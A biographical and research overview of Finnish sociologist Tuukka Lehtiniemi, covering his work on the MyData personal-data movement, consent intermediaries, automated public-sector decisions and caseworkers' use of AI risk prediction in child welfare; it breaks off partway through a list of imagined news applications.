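# Tuukka Lehtiniemi: his research on personal data, automation and AI in Finland

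## Education, doctorate and the move to the University of Helsinki

Tuukka Lehtiniemi is a Finnish economic sociologist at the University of Helsinki's Centre for Consumer Society Research. He studies the economy around personal data, and the automated and AI systems that organisations build with such data. He often examines how people's ideas about the economy shape the uses they invent for new technology. He has studied this among Finnish activists who want individuals to control their own data, among child welfare workers, and in prisons where inmates label text for AI developers.

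### From engineering to the study of data

Lehtiniemi came to sociology after taking master's degrees in electrical and communications engineering and in economics, and then working outside the university. The author notes to the Finland chapter of *Automating Society Report 2020* (Ruckenstein and Lehtiniemi, 2020) describe this earlier work as expert positions in the Finnish public sector.

In his doctoral thesis, *Imagining the Data Economy*, Lehtiniemi (2020) recounts his return to academia. He asked Marko Turpeinen, an adjunct professor, how a latecomer might begin doctoral studies. He soon quit his job to join a research project, with the task of getting admitted to a doctoral programme.

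He came to the Helsinki Institute for Information Technology through the project in the summer and early autumn of 2014, joining a consortium of researchers from several disciplines who were studying data and knowledge work. He already knew the enthusiastic literature on big data and online platforms, and through his reading for the project he discovered its critics, including the media scholars Mark Andrejevic and José van Dijck. His first research questions were still close to an economist's. He asked whether people were becoming economic actors towards their own data, and what taking part in a data economy would mean for them. He did not begin to ask whether anyone should want this until he had spent longer reading the critical literature.

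The topic of his publications changed in the same years. An automatically compiled bibliography, *Tuukka Lehtiniemi*, lists a 2015 workshop paper on public transport access as a predictor of house prices in the Helsinki region. The next entry, from 2016, is about people's control over their "digital footprint", the data they leave behind.

### Datafication, the data economy, data activism and MyData

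Datafication means using information technology to turn aspects of people's lives into quantified data. It differs from digitalisation, which moves existing records and processes into digital form. A shop that replaces paper receipts with electronic ones has digitalised its bookkeeping. If it also records what each customer buys and predicts the next purchase, it has datafied its customers' habits. Lehtiniemi traces the idea to Shoshana Zuboff's research on computerised workplaces in the 1980s, where the machines that automated a task also produced data about it. The word is usually credited to Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Kenneth Cukier, who proposed it in 2013. Lehtiniemi treats datafication as a change in society more than a technical capacity, because so much depends on who uses the data and why.

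The data economy is the economic system that provides goods and services on the basis of personal data, meaning any data that relate to a person or result from what that person does. Lehtiniemi defines this economy by its function of meeting human needs, so it includes free services and public goods as well as things sold on a market. This broad definition makes the data economy hard to measure, since national statistics mostly count market exchange. One estimate he cites put the European data economy at 335.5 billion euros in 2017, or 2.4% of the European Union's GDP, but that figure includes data unrelated to individuals. Company accounts illustrate the scale more concretely. In 2018 advertising brought in about 86% of Google's revenue of 136 billion dollars and more than 98% of Facebook's 56 billion, and both firms used personal data to decide who saw which advertisement.

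Data activism is civic and political action in response to the uneven distribution of data and of the ability to use it. Large platform companies can collect and analyse data on a scale that small firms and public bodies often cannot match, and the people described by the data have few ways to use it for their own purposes. Data activism can serve different political aims. In their January 2019 article *The social imaginaries of data activism*, Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein point out that open government data can help citizens hold a government to account, but can just as well be used to argue for privatisation and deregulation.

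MyData is an initiative, begun in Finland, to give individuals control over the use of their personal data. It started in a working group of Open Knowledge Finland, whose members campaigned for anyone to be free to use and redistribute the data that public authorities produce, a principle known as open data. MyData applies a version of this principle to personal data, holding that individuals should be free to use, reuse and pass on the data that organisations hold about them. Members of the group set out the idea in a Finnish-language study for the Ministry of Transport and Communications in 2014, and an English white paper followed in 2015.

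In the white paper *MyData*, Poikola, Kuikkaniemi and Honko set out three principles. People should have the right and the practical means to manage their data and privacy, the data should be easy to obtain in machine-readable form, and a shared infrastructure should let people change service providers without leaving their data behind. The central device is an account that holds the permissions a person has granted to services. The data can pass from the organisation that holds them to the service that uses them without going through the account. *MyData* promises that digital rights and business growth will advance together, a promise Lehtiniemi examines at length in his later research.

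Poikola and colleagues list Lehtiniemi among seven contributors to the white paper, separately from its three authors, but do not specify what he contributed. In his thesis he thanks two of those authors, Antti Poikola and Kai Kuikkaniemi, and describes himself as both sympathetic and critical towards the activists from the beginning, which he admits was at times a balancing act. He therefore studied MyData as a critic who took part in the initiative, which gave him unusual access but also some closeness to the people whose ideas he was judging.

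### The doctorate at Turku

Lehtiniemi earned his doctorate at the University of Turku in economic sociology, which studies economic life together with the institutions, culture and power relations around it. Pekka Räsänen, a professor in Turku's Department of Social Research, agreed to supervise him even though he had not trained in the field. His co-supervisor was Minna Ruckenstein, an anthropologist at the Centre for Consumer Society Research in Helsinki. Lehtiniemi writes in his acknowledgements that it must have been an experience for her to supervise "an engineer-economist who wants to be an economic sociologist".

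The 190-page thesis appeared in April 2020. It consists of four peer-reviewed articles, published between 2017 and 2020, and a long introduction that compares rival imaginaries, or collectively held beliefs about how the data economy works and should work. He wrote one article alone and one each with Yki Kortesniemi, Jesse Haapoja and Ruckenstein.

Helen Kennedy of the University of Sheffield and Stefania Milan of the University of Amsterdam reviewed the manuscript. Ingrid Schneider, of the University of Hamburg's informatics department, was the opponent, the scholar who questions the candidate at the public examination. Kennedy and Milan were a close fit as reviewers because they had helped shape the concept of data activism, and Lehtiniemi draws his definition of it partly from their publications.

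Lehtiniemi received funding for his doctorate from Tekes, then the Finnish state's funding agency for innovation, and from the Helsingin Sanomat Foundation, the Kone Foundation, the KAUTE foundation and the Turku Center for Welfare Research. In 2018 he held a fellowship at the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin.

Lehtiniemi calls Turku, which awarded his degree, one of his four academic homes during these years. The others were the Digital Content Communities research group at Aalto University, the Centre for Consumer Society Research in Helsinki, and Rajapinta, a scientific association.

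### Helsinki and the work with Minna Ruckenstein

The affiliations on his papers give an approximate date for the move to Helsinki. *Our data futures*, a 2018 conference abstract by Ruckenstein and Lehtiniemi, gives only Aalto University beside his name. Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein's January 2019 article lists him first at the Centre for Consumer Society Research and second at Aalto's Department of Computer Science, with the Helsinki centre as his postal address. He had therefore joined the centre by the beginning of 2019, more than a year before the Turku thesis appeared, and was affiliated with both institutions for a time. Ruckenstein and Lehtiniemi's 2020 report chapter describes him as a postdoctoral researcher at the centre and Aalto as a former employer.

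Ruckenstein was a journalist and an independent consultant before she entered academia. In 2020 she was an associate professor and led a research group on algorithmic systems and datafication. The Prison and Probation Service of Finland has since listed her as a professor. She and Lehtiniemi began collaborating before he took his post in Helsinki. Both began observing and participating in MyData in 2014, and over the next four years they worked with software developers and data activists in three research projects on health and knowledge work.

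The start was awkward. Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein recall joint meetings where they sat through slide after slide of databases and data flows, with no obvious place for the questions that social scientists wanted to raise. The activists pressed them to offer solutions as well as criticism, which pushed them into trying to influence the initiative while they studied it.

Their joint works from the following years include:

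- 2018: *Our data futures*, the conference abstract, on the part that social scientists can play in data activism.
- January 2019: *The social imaginaries of data activism*, in the journal *Big Data & Society*. It is also one of the four articles in his thesis.
- 2020: the research chapter on Finland in *Automating Society Report 2020*, a survey of automated decision-making from the organisation AlgorithmWatch.
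- October 2020: a panel at the online conference of the Association of Internet Researchers, which Kaun, Velkova and colleagues (2020) presented under the title *In the Shadows of the Digital Economy*. Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein were two of its eight members, and AI training in prisons was among its subjects.

The two also wrote a book chapter on prisoners who train AI. They have since worked together in REPAIR, a research consortium on the breakdown and renewal of algorithmic systems. Ruckenstein leads the consortium, which brings together researchers from the universities of Helsinki and Tampere and from LUT University, according to the Research Council of Finland's project page, *Valuable breakages*. In *What if it doesn't go wrong when prisoners train AI?*, Lehtiniemi explains that the prison research became one of REPAIR's case studies.

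### Recent post and publications

Euronews (2024) described Lehtiniemi in September 2024 as a researcher at the University of Helsinki. *Generative AI and News Consumption* (Kiskola, Rydenfelt and colleagues, 2025), a paper on AI-based news applications for a leading conference on human-computer interaction, lists him the following spring as the last of nine authors and still gives his affiliation as the Centre for Consumer Society Research.

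His next dated publication is a guest editorial in *Science & Technology Studies* of 15 December 2025, written with his Helsinki colleague Heta Tarkkala. *Repairing (with) Algorithmic Systems* (Lehtiniemi and Tarkkala, 2025) introduces five case studies of public-sector organisations. It lists his affiliation as the University of Helsinki, with no centre or job title, and credits REPAIR with funding his share of the work.

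The editorial extends his earlier interest in expectations about technology to what happens when the technology fails. Software companies commonly release unfinished products and fix them while people use them. Lehtiniemi and Tarkkala argue that this practice is poorly suited to public services, where a faulty system can treat citizens unequally or damage their trust. They also borrow a distinction between repair that preserves an existing order and repair that replaces it with a new one, which may not be better for the people who work in it. In Ruckenstein's contribution to the issue, for instance, physicians said that a new healthcare data platform meant to improve their work left them with repetitive tasks that kept them from helping patients.

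Lehtiniemi and Tarkkala also suggest that when AI tools are on offer, officials may come to see the problems those tools can address as the ones that need fixing, and money may shift away from familiar remedies. This rests mainly on an analysis of the websites of companies that sell AI for the care of older people. The websites are good evidence of how the industry describes care, but much weaker evidence of how public bodies spend their budgets.

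## Analysis of data services and a study of the MyData movement

In the four articles of his thesis, Lehtiniemi examines what would change if people could control the data that organisations hold about them. He calls this data agency, the capability to act intentionally in relation to the production and use of personal data. In two articles from 2017, he analyses services that promise such control. In the other two, from 2019 and 2020, he studies the activists who campaign for it.

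### Consent intermediaries

Consent is one of six legal grounds on which organisations in the European Union may process personal data, and it requires the most from the individual. People are supposed to assess each use of their data and agree only if the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Legal scholars call this privacy self-management. Few people do it well. In a 2015 European survey, only 18% of respondents said they read privacy policies in full.

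Several start-ups and research projects offered services that let people grant, review and withdraw their consents in one place. In *Can the obstacles to privacy self-management be overcome?* (2017), Lehtiniemi and Yki Kortesniemi, of Aalto University's computer science department, called these services consent intermediaries. They took eight obstacles from earlier privacy research and considered how far an intermediary could remove each one.

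| Obstacle | Why it makes consent difficult | What an intermediary could do |
|---|---|---|
| Timing and duration | People consent once, for an immediate benefit, while harms may develop over years | Solve it, by letting people revisit and revoke consents |
| Non-negotiability | The service dictates the terms, and people can only take them or leave them | Solve it, by bargaining for many users together |
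| Scale | People face more decisions than they can study | Solve it, by making each decision easy enough |
| Aggregation | Combined data reveal things that no single dataset contains | Ease it, by making people aware of what their data may reveal |
| Downstream use | Data reach new parties through sale, hacking or state surveillance | Ease it, by tracing the data flows that people have agreed to |
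| Cognitive demands | People have limited time and rely on mental shortcuts | Ease it, by automating some decisions |
| Social norms | Other people's expectations restrict the choice | Nothing, while each person decides alone |
| Social nature of data | One person's data also concern other people | Nothing, while each person decides alone |

Moving all the consents to one screen achieves little by itself. An intermediary becomes useful because it stands between many users and many firms. It could base recommendations on earlier users' decisions, let people automatically follow a privacy organisation's advice, or press a company for better terms on behalf of all its users.

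Better tools do not remove the last two obstacles, which have other causes. A man who uploads his DNA to a genealogy site also discloses part of his sister's, and giving him a better consent screen gives her no say. A student who refuses the terms of the messaging app where classmates arrange everything misses those conversations.

Lehtiniemi and Kortesniemi also warn that the intermediary gains power over its users, since its operators choose the default settings and can steer people towards particular decisions. They based their conceptual analysis on published research and did not test a running service, so "solvable" means only that the design of self-management does not rule out a solution.

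### Personal data spaces and surveillance capitalism

In his second article of 2017, *Personal data spaces*, Lehtiniemi turned from privacy to economics. A personal data space is a service that stores a person's data and lets them manage who uses it. His three examples were Cozy Cloud and Meeco, both from small start-ups, and openPDS, from a research project at the MIT Media Lab. He interviewed three developers, analysed developers' answers to a European Commission questionnaire, and tried two of the services.

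He compared the developers' plans with Shoshana Zuboff's model of surveillance capitalism, an economic system in which companies profit from predicting and influencing behaviour. The model has roughly four steps:

1. A company treats data about people as a resource there for the taking, and extracts the data by monitoring what people do.
2. It accumulates the data as a form of capital that its users and rivals cannot reach.
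3. It analyses the data to predict what people will do, and to influence it.
4. It sells services built on those predictions to paying customers, who are usually other businesses.

Google is the standard example. The company first used some of the data about its visitors to improve its search engine and regarded the rest as surplus. It then began using the surplus to estimate how likely a person was to be interested in an advertisement, and auctioned the chance to reach that person to advertisers. Zuboff argues that other firms came to copy this model by default.

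The developers of personal data spaces hoped to intervene at the first three steps. Users would gather their data in their own store, so a company would have to ask for access. They could pass the data on to a competitor, which would end the first company's exclusive hold on it. They could also have the analysis run inside the store and release only the result. A delivery firm might learn that a customer is usually at home on Tuesday evenings without receiving a record of the customer's movements. Users could even make some predictions unnecessary by saying what they wanted, such as a bicycle, so that shops would not have to guess it from browsing history.

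The fourth step remains in a different form. The developers wanted consumers to drive the market and receive more of its benefits, but they also promised companies more accurate and more intimate data for personalisation and targeting. Lehtiniemi therefore concluded that they aimed to intensify datafication while changing who benefited from it. His material shows what developers expected users to do, which is weak evidence of what users would do. In 2019 the two start-ups were still in business, and openPDS appeared to be dormant.

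### What the activists agreed on and where they split

About 700 people came to Helsinki in August 2016 for the first international MyData conference. In *Data agency at stake* (2020), Lehtiniemi and Jesse Haapoja, then a doctoral student with a background in social psychology, used the conference to study the new movement's aims while its members were still deciding on them. They transcribed twelve keynote talks and the discussions after them, about seven hours in all, and collected 750 anonymous messages that the audience had sent during the talks.

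They used frame analysis. A frame is a way of presenting a situation that identifies a problem, proposes a remedy and gives people a reason to act. The researchers first worked separately to code the passages about participation in the data economy, then reclassified the passages together until they had six frames.

Speakers broadly agreed on three of these. Nine said that new technology and European data protection law had made change possible. Eight said that individuals lacked agency over their data and needed tools to gain it. Nine expected individual control to help companies too, because people would direct their data to firms that currently had none.

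The speakers disagreed over what people should do with their new agency. Four argued for what Lehtiniemi and Haapoja call market symmetry, in which individuals treat their data as an asset, as companies do, and exchange them for services they want. Two argued from fundamental rights. They objected to turning personal data into a commodity and wanted people to help decide how data are used and who shares in the proceeds. Another dispute was over whether Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon should be allowed to benefit from MyData at all. The audience was also divided. Among the lessons of the conference, audience members voted up both "personal data is property" and "personal data is not property".

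Lehtiniemi and Haapoja argue that working with companies favours the market frame. A start-up can easily see what it would gain from a market in personal data, and nobody at the conference made companies an equally concrete offer in terms of rights. The argument is plausible but rests on few speakers. The organisers picked all twelve, and at least six used neither frame. One of the two who argued from rights worked for a private company, so a speaker's employer did not determine which frame they used.

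Lehtiniemi's article with Ruckenstein draws on a much longer involvement with the movement. The two worked on joint projects with developers, followed a 450-member Facebook group and attended three annual conferences as organisers, presenters and observers. Lehtiniemi also took part in an industry alliance that was developing a national MyData model through pilot projects.

The researchers describe two imaginaries within the MyData initiative. In the technological imaginary, people correct social problems by building better data infrastructure. In the socio-critical imaginary, people doubt that infrastructure can do this while the economic interests around it stay the same. The first was most common among technology developers. The researchers themselves held the second, which they acquired through their training in social science.

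To connect the two, Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein used the political theorist Langdon Winner's idea of reverse adaptation, in which people adjust to the requirements of a technical system that was supposed to serve them. MyData activists had a similar complaint about the data economy, which they said had reduced people to sources of information. Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein applied this complaint to MyData itself. If control over data mostly led people to trade more of it, the initiative could strengthen the system it was meant to change.

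At the 2017 conference they brought their criticism to the activists in a series of sessions called "Our Data", which they hosted with Valérie Peugeot of Orange Labs, the research arm of the French telecoms company. The discussions produced several proposals, including collective rules on acceptable uses, cooperatives that hold their members' data, and organised refusal to hand data over.

### The dominant, market and citizen imaginaries

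In the introduction to the thesis, Lehtiniemi connects the articles by comparing three imaginaries. He reconstructs the dominant one from other scholars' research. In it, companies may take data and profit from them, a firm that collects less than its rivals falls behind, and people are the source of the data and the target of the predictions. Many people dislike this but have come to think resisting is pointless.

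The market imaginary and the citizen imaginary both begin with data agency. In the market imaginary, agency means that people choose which companies may use their data, based on what benefits them, and competition for their permission improves the whole economy. In the citizen imaginary, agency includes a collective say in what data is used for, and data can serve a common good as well as private benefit. The citizen imaginary can include a market, but its participants must follow rules that the people the data is about have helped to set.

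He expects the market version to spread more easily, mainly because the people adopting it would have to change so little. Developers already like to solve problems by building tools for individuals. The General Data Protection Regulation gives individuals the right to obtain their data in machine-readable form, so a service can build on that right immediately. Companies without much data see a way to get some. Markets are also familiar, and politicians and investors need little persuasion to try another one. This is his judgement about which idea fits its surroundings, and he leaves the eventual outcome open.

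He still considers the market version a precarious basis for a better data economy, because it assumes that companies will offer services worth choosing once data can move freely, and that people can recognise and choose those services. The study of consent intermediaries gives good reason to doubt the second assumption. Formal control over data also doesn't guarantee bargaining power. People short of money may have to give up their data to get insurance or housing, and privacy could become something only the wealthy can afford. Companies could also obtain more intimate data than before and cite the individual's permission as justification.

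Health records are an example of how the versions differ. Suppose a woman has diabetes, and her hospital, her pharmacy and the maker of her glucose monitor each hold part of her records. Under the dominant arrangement, the monitor's maker studies her readings to improve and sell its products without giving her a say.

In the market version, the patient collects her records in a personal data space. She lets one diet app read them in return for tailored advice and turns down another that offers worse terms. If enough patients do the same, the manufacturer loses its exclusive hold on the readings and app makers have to compete. But if an insurer offers a discount for the same records, a patient who is behind on the rent may not feel able to decline. Lehtiniemi and Ruckenstein warn that diseases might become a source of income in this way. A patient's records may also reveal something about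 the health risks of her children, who have not consented.

In the citizen version, she and other patients put their records into a data commons, a shared resource whose members set and enforce the rules of access. They might give a university study access for two years, charge a drug company, and refuse insurers. She gains a say over uses that she could not have negotiated alone, but she may be outvoted. The commons protects her from the insurer only if its members, or the law, prevent patients from selling their own copies. Her children still have no vote unless the members give them one.

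### The case for markets and the limits of the critique

The activists had specific reasons for trusting markets. One keynote speaker from a small company described data collection as an arms race that such firms could not win. If customers could take their data elsewhere, newcomers would compete on the quality of their services, and every company would have a reason to earn its customers' trust. A developer compared data with physical property, which gives people freedom because they can use what they own to improve their lives. Another responded to the worry about endless consent decisions by proposing that people let software make some of them. The activists also argued on practical grounds that MyData could change the digital environment only through services that somebody would build and pay for, and they expected companies to do it.

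Lehtiniemi accepts part of this. People can hardly contest how organisations use their data if they have no means of expressing a choice, so he would keep individual control and add collective rules. In one of his proposals, the users of an intermediary would jointly decide the terms on which it shares data, like those of a licence. A company might receive the data for a single purpose and a limited time, and have to submit to an audit.

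His comparison is uneven, however. He tests the market version against research on how people behave when they consent, but mostly just sketches the citizen version. Collective decisions also take time and knowledge, and a patient who never reads privacy policies may not attend the meetings of a data commons either. None of the four articles includes a study of ordinary users under either arrangement. Lehtiniemi acknowledges that experts rather than laypeople set the activists' aims, that there are few workable rules for governing data commons, and that outsiders have long taken over commons for their own ends.

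His closeness to the movement gave him access to evidence but also influenced it. The conference organisers let him and Haapoja collect their material at the event, where the two also helped to arrange a workshop. Commission staff shared the developers' questionnaire answers with his research project. Over four years he could also observe disagreements that a white paper would play down. But he and Ruckenstein promoted the collective view that he later compared with the market view, and he admits that the citizen imaginary was less fully articulated in his material. Two keynote speakers had argued along these lines a year before the "Our Data" sessions, so he and Ruckenstein did not simply invent the view. He also concedes that a researcher who had entered the field another way would have described it differently.

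Other scholars' research from the end of this period supports the division he found. In 2019, Barbara Prainsack drew much the same line between advocates of individual and collective control in the wider debate on the power of data companies. In the same year, Davide Beraldo and Stefania Milan distinguished activists who use data as a tool for another cause from activists for whom the data themselves are at stake. MyData's supporters belong mainly to the second group. This helps to explain why the market attracts them, because a campaign for control over data, unlike one against pollution, doesn't settle what the data are for, and companies are ready to offer uses.

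Linnet Taylor, a scholar of data justice, more bluntly called MyData's Nordic model "a libertarian fantasy worth engaging with" in the title of a 2018 blog post. Lehtiniemi shares some of her concern about exporting the model. In a country without Finland's high level of trust or the European Union's data rights, the same tools might leave people exposed to the market or help the state watch them.

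### MyData in 2025

MyData has since moved somewhat towards the citizen version, at least in how its leaders describe it. In 2018 it became an international non-profit organisation, MyData Global. In *MyData in Motion*, the fourth edition of the movement's white paper, Bowyer, Lähteenoja and Wilson (2025) call ownership an imperfect framework for personal data, because several parties can hold and use the same data at once. They prefer to speak of rights and agency, as the minority at the 2016 conference did. They want to empower people as citizens as well as consumers. They also include data unions, trusts and commons among the organisations that could act as operators, their term for intermediaries that manage data on people's behalf.

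The market is still part of the MyData design. Operators are meant to compete with one another while remaining able to exchange data, rather like telephone companies, and small businesses are meant to get a fairer chance against the large platforms. MyData Global has certified more than 70 operators, which shows that the idea has attracted suppliers, but certification does not establish that an operator's users have any collective say over its rules.

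Bowyer and colleagues also concede much of what Lehtiniemi feared about relying on formal control. They write that legal rights over data are often difficult to use in practice, and that network effects and economies of scale still favour the largest companies. They place some hope in personal AI assistants that would work for the individual and make data easier to handle. Such assistants could relieve the cognitive demands that Lehtiniemi and Kortesniemi described in 2017. But the same technology worsens the aggregation problem that Lehtiniemi and Kortesniemi raised, because generative AI can infer things about individuals from seemingly anonymous data, and people cannot easily withhold consent for data that do not appear to be about them.

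## Interviews and expert workshops on AI in public services and news

In the year he completed his thesis, Lehtiniemi also wrote about public authorities, which hold a great deal of personal data that people cannot simply decline to provide. His chapter with Ruckenstein in *Automating Society Report 2020* covers automated decision-making, the use of software to make or prepare decisions about people. Ruckenstein and Lehtiniemi describe this as a framework rather than a stand-alone technology, because it includes how an organisation makes decisions and the political and economic conditions it works under. In 2020, Finnish authorities were under pressure to do more with less money, and many hoped automation would help.

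The Tax Administration already left more than 80% of its decisions entirely to software, and said a ban would force it to hire over 2,000 people. In November 2019 Maija Sakslin, a Deputy Parliamentary Ombudsperson who oversees whether authorities follow the law, found the practice unlawful because of two faults that better software could not have fixed. No statute specified which matters a computer could decide. The agency had named an owner for each automated process, but Sakslin thought this left the personal accountability of individual officials unclear.

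The Finnish Immigration Service (Migri) wanted to automate simple decisions in the applicant's favour and leave refusals and asylum cases to officials. Even with these limits, the plan could affect a large share of its work. Of the 104,000 decisions Migri made in 2019, about 71,000 concerned residence permits, and 87% of those were positive. Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee criticised the bill that would have allowed the automation and asked for one general law instead of separate rules for each authority.

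In a more ambitious project in 2018, Eksote, the social and healthcare district of South Karelia, combined data from maternity clinics, kindergartens, schools, health care and social services to predict which children would run into serious problems. The model produced 1,340 risk factors, including a child's bad teeth and a parent's missed clinic appointments. The developers wanted it to raise an alarm about individual children, but the law barred them from continuously combining identifiable records from different branches of government. They were left with a general list of risk factors, and Ruckenstein and Lehtiniemi doubted that experienced social workers would learn much from it. In 2019 Eksote began a similar project on young adults and planned to examine whether it could run the model on a person's own data with that person's consent.

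### What has changed since 2020

Finland now has a general law on administrative decisions that close a case without an official reviewing them. The amending act, Finlex's *Lag om ändring av förvaltningslagen* (2023), adds a chapter on these decisions to the Administrative Procedure Act. According to *Automated decision-making*, an account of the reform by the pension insurer Varma, the law took effect on 1 May 2023 and allows automation only where a matter needs no individual consideration. Authorities must also disclose what they automate. The Finnish Patent and Registration Office (PRH) publishes its decisions to introduce such procedures.

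Two researchers read all the statements that organisations and others submitted while the law was being prepared. They found the views of citizens "conspicuously absent" and thought the reform mainly served to keep existing systems running, according to the University of Helsinki's *Digital administration turns citizens into quality controllers*.

Migri now automates decisions on eight types of residence permit. Finér (2026), in *Raportti*, summarises a study by the think tank Demos Helsinki, which found that Migri's staff spend more of their time on complicated cases, quality control and testing the systems. The study found no quick savings in Finland, Sweden or Norway. The Finnish government nevertheless wants an AI-based public sector by 2031, with productivity up by 20%, according to the Taiwanese news agency CNA's *芬蘭公部門2031年前全面導入AI 70萬員工受衝擊* (2026). The question of who is responsible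 for a machine's decision has also come up again in the municipality of Humppila, which has given AI some of the work of its administrative and technical directors. Demokraatti's *Tutkinta käyntiin* (2026) reports that a Deputy Ombudsman will examine the question there.

The new chapter of the act covers only decisions that software makes alone, which is narrower than Ruckenstein and Lehtiniemi's idea of automated decision-making. It does not apply to tools that only advise an official, such as one Lehtiniemi studied in child welfare.

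### The child welfare pilots

In 2021 a Finnish regional organisation for social and health services began pilots in which a small team of caseworkers used AI to predict severe risks to children. In *Contextual social valences for artificial intelligence*, Lehtiniemi (2023) asked what caseworkers wanted from such a tool and what happened when they took it into meetings with families.

Cost was a large part of the motive. In Finland about 10% of service users account for about 80% of care costs, so identifying those people early might mean helping them sooner and spending less. The organisation had been experimenting with predictive models since 2018 and had identified several groups of heavy users, including people with repeated emergency visits to mental health clinics and young people with substance abuse problems. A data analytics professional whom Lehtiniemi calls Lina (all his interviewees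 have pseudonyms) thought the tool would be worth its price if it prevented even some custody cases.

The organisation worked with an AI company, which built the model from existing records. These included diagnoses, prescriptions, medical tests, contacts with social workers, notifications about children and earlier interventions. The model learned which combinations of entries tended to accompany an emergency placement or a child being taken into custody. It then looked for similar combinations in a new family's records and predicted the risk months or more ahead. Each prediction was about one child but also drew on the parents' histories, such as a mother's prescriptions. Data on welfare benefits were missing because a different authority handles them.

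The team met families after a child welfare notification, a report that a child may need help, and assessed what support they needed. A caseworker who wanted to use the tool first asked the family for consent. The screen then showed whether the child's risk was elevated, yes or no, and listed the factors that contributed to the result. Caseworkers could decide what to do with the result.

Lehtiniemi conducted twelve video interviews, most lasting 60 to 90 minutes. Before the pilots, he spoke to caseworkers and an IT professional who knew the tool. After them, he asked professionals about their experience with it. He coded the transcripts for what people expected AI to do in social work, and used training videos, reports and presentations to understand how the tool worked.

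### What the caseworkers expected

An AI valence is an expectation, held in a particular social setting, of what AI is worth and how it will perform. Lehtiniemi adapted the term from Brittany Fiore-Gartland and Gina Neff, who had studied what people in health and wellness communities expected of data. Such expectations influence what developers build. If everyone assumes that AI's value lies in prediction, companies will offer predictions to professions that may need something else.

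Enthusiasts usually expect prediction to improve any field that adopts it, while critics expect it to bring bias, error and discrimination wherever it is used. Lehtiniemi admits that he began with the critics' view. He came to think that both sides treated social work merely as a place where AI is introduced and has effects, and that neither had asked what social workers needed.

The caseworkers hoped, more modestly, that AI would find the important information about a client. Client information builds up over years in several services and IT systems, and nobody has time to find it all. One caseworker said the tool might bring up a parent's positive drug test when the notification had been about something else, making it possible to discuss the risk to the child.

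The caseworkers did not expect the tool to replace their own knowledge of the client. They regarded its result as a fact about the tool, and still had to find out from the family what it meant. Sonja compared the result to a bank statement that she and a client might look at together. She may already know that the client has gambled the money away, but the statement lets them start discussing it. Because the caseworkers treated a prediction as something to ask about, they did not worry much about its accuracy.

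Social workers also learn to consider people's circumstances, and the caseworkers thought the model left out too many of them. Leo said that a fairly minor problem can overwhelm one family but not another that looks the same. Heidi had seen children from the same home cope quite differently with a parent's addiction. Mikael pointed out that people sometimes overcome an addiction, but the AI uses only their history. Much of a caseworker's job is to help people change, and a model that predicts similar futures for people with similar pasts doesn't account for the possibility that they succeed.

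The tool predicted the risk of custody, which caused trouble in meetings with families. Custody comes after many milder forms of support and is rarely an immediate concern when a caseworker assesses a notification. But to use the tool, the caseworker had to ask the family for permission to check that risk. Asking respected the family's privacy, but it also meant bringing up one of the worst things that could happen to them. Leo recalled a family who became so furious at the request that the staff considered calling security.

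Lehtiniemi concludes that AI should help professionals reach a judgement rather than make it for them. If a school reports that a boy keeps missing classes, the piloted tool might place him in a high-risk group. The kind of tool Lehtiniemi has in mind might instead show the caseworker that the boy saw a counsellor at another service last spring, so that the caseworker can ask the family how it went.

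The interviews also show how hard such a tool would be to design. One caseworker had met a family about a child's behaviour and found years of the mother's health problems on the screen, which the caseworker had no reason to see. Another preferred to meet clients before looking closely at their files, and felt that the tool was feeding prejudice. Somebody has to decide what is relevant before the caseworker sees it, and Lehtiniemi does not say how. The complaint about prejudice also weakens his argument that errors do less damage when AI only has a supporting role, because a misleading result can influence a caseworker who never formally relies on it.

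Lehtiniemi conducted only twelve interviews. The caseworkers who used the tool were not the ones he had interviewed beforehand, so he could not track how anyone's expectations changed. He also noticed that people further from the tool's development talked about AI in general terms, which was not what he wanted to study. His results therefore show that some caseworkers close to the project had specific expectations, but give little indication of how common these are in the profession.

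The interviews also cannot show whether prediction would help children. Lehtiniemi did not aim to test whether the predictions came true, and he did not interview families. Supporters argue that predictive models make decisions more systematic and less prone to error, and the opinions of professionals whose judgement a model might displace cannot refute that. One interviewee, Maria, wanted something close to what the developers were offering. She hoped that AI would find what she could not, so that a case would not reach her a year later in a worse state.

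### When staff cannot easily ignore a score

The Finnish caseworkers could ignore a result they disagreed with. Lehtiniemi attributes this to their professional independence and to the fact that no one required them to follow the tool. He contrasts them with the US child welfare workers in Anna Kawakami's research, who felt pressure from their organisation to use predictive tools even though they knew how much the tools left out.

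In *Reimagining AI in Social Work*, Wassall, Ashurst and colleagues (2024) describe a well-documented American system, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. It uses more than 100 variables from jail, welfare, health and other records to produce a risk score, which helps child protection hotline staff decide whether to open an investigation. A Finnish caseworker could ask the family about a doubtful result, but hotline staff must decide before any such meeting.

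Pressure can also be fairly mild. Sweden's public employment service has used a machine learning system since 2020 to help decide which jobseekers need more personal support. Officers still formally make the decision, but Finér reports that they must give separate reasons if they depart from the system's recommendation. Agreeing takes less work, so a busy officer has a reason to agree. If the Finnish caseworkers had faced the same rule, they would probably have said more about accuracy.

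Wassall and colleagues interviewed thirteen British social work professionals in February and March 2023, some months after Lehtiniemi submitted his article. All thirteen opposed using algorithmic systems in decisions about clients. They were more interested in help with searching and administration. Six suggested that AI could find suitable services, such as counselling in a particular borough for an 11-year-old boy affected by domestic violence. One social worker said that managers, police and health services already share the big decisions, and that the small everyday ones are harder.

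This is close to what the Finnish caseworkers said and gives Lehtiniemi's conclusion some support from another country. But only five of the thirteen worked on the front line, and four of those five had little experience of AI in their jobs. Most were therefore judging AI from a distance, and Lehtiniemi had found that people's expectations become general when they do that.

Austrian employment counsellors have similar hopes. Zenkl interviewed 23 of them for *The taming of sociodigital anticipations* and found that they imagined AI giving them back time and discretion for their clients, although they blamed earlier computer systems for the loss of both. But employers may not buy AI for that purpose. After the Finnish pilots ended, the organisation kept experimenting with ways to predict who would become a heavy user of its services.

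### Imagined AI applications for news

The caseworkers could talk about an existing tool, but for their 2025 study of generative AI in news, Kiskola and colleagues used design fictions, stories and mock-ups of imaginary products that researchers use to start a discussion of their consequences. Lehtiniemi had already written about personalised media content with two of his eight co-authors on the study, Henrik Rydenfelt and Lauri Haapanen.

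The team collected ideas from researchers in two workshops, turned them into twelve fictions and reduced these to six:

- *Zenith* is a cheerful assistant that passes on the news like a close friend.
- *NewsComics* turns news stories into comics for a particular child.
- *Discover* adds background to an article, along with reviews by an online community.
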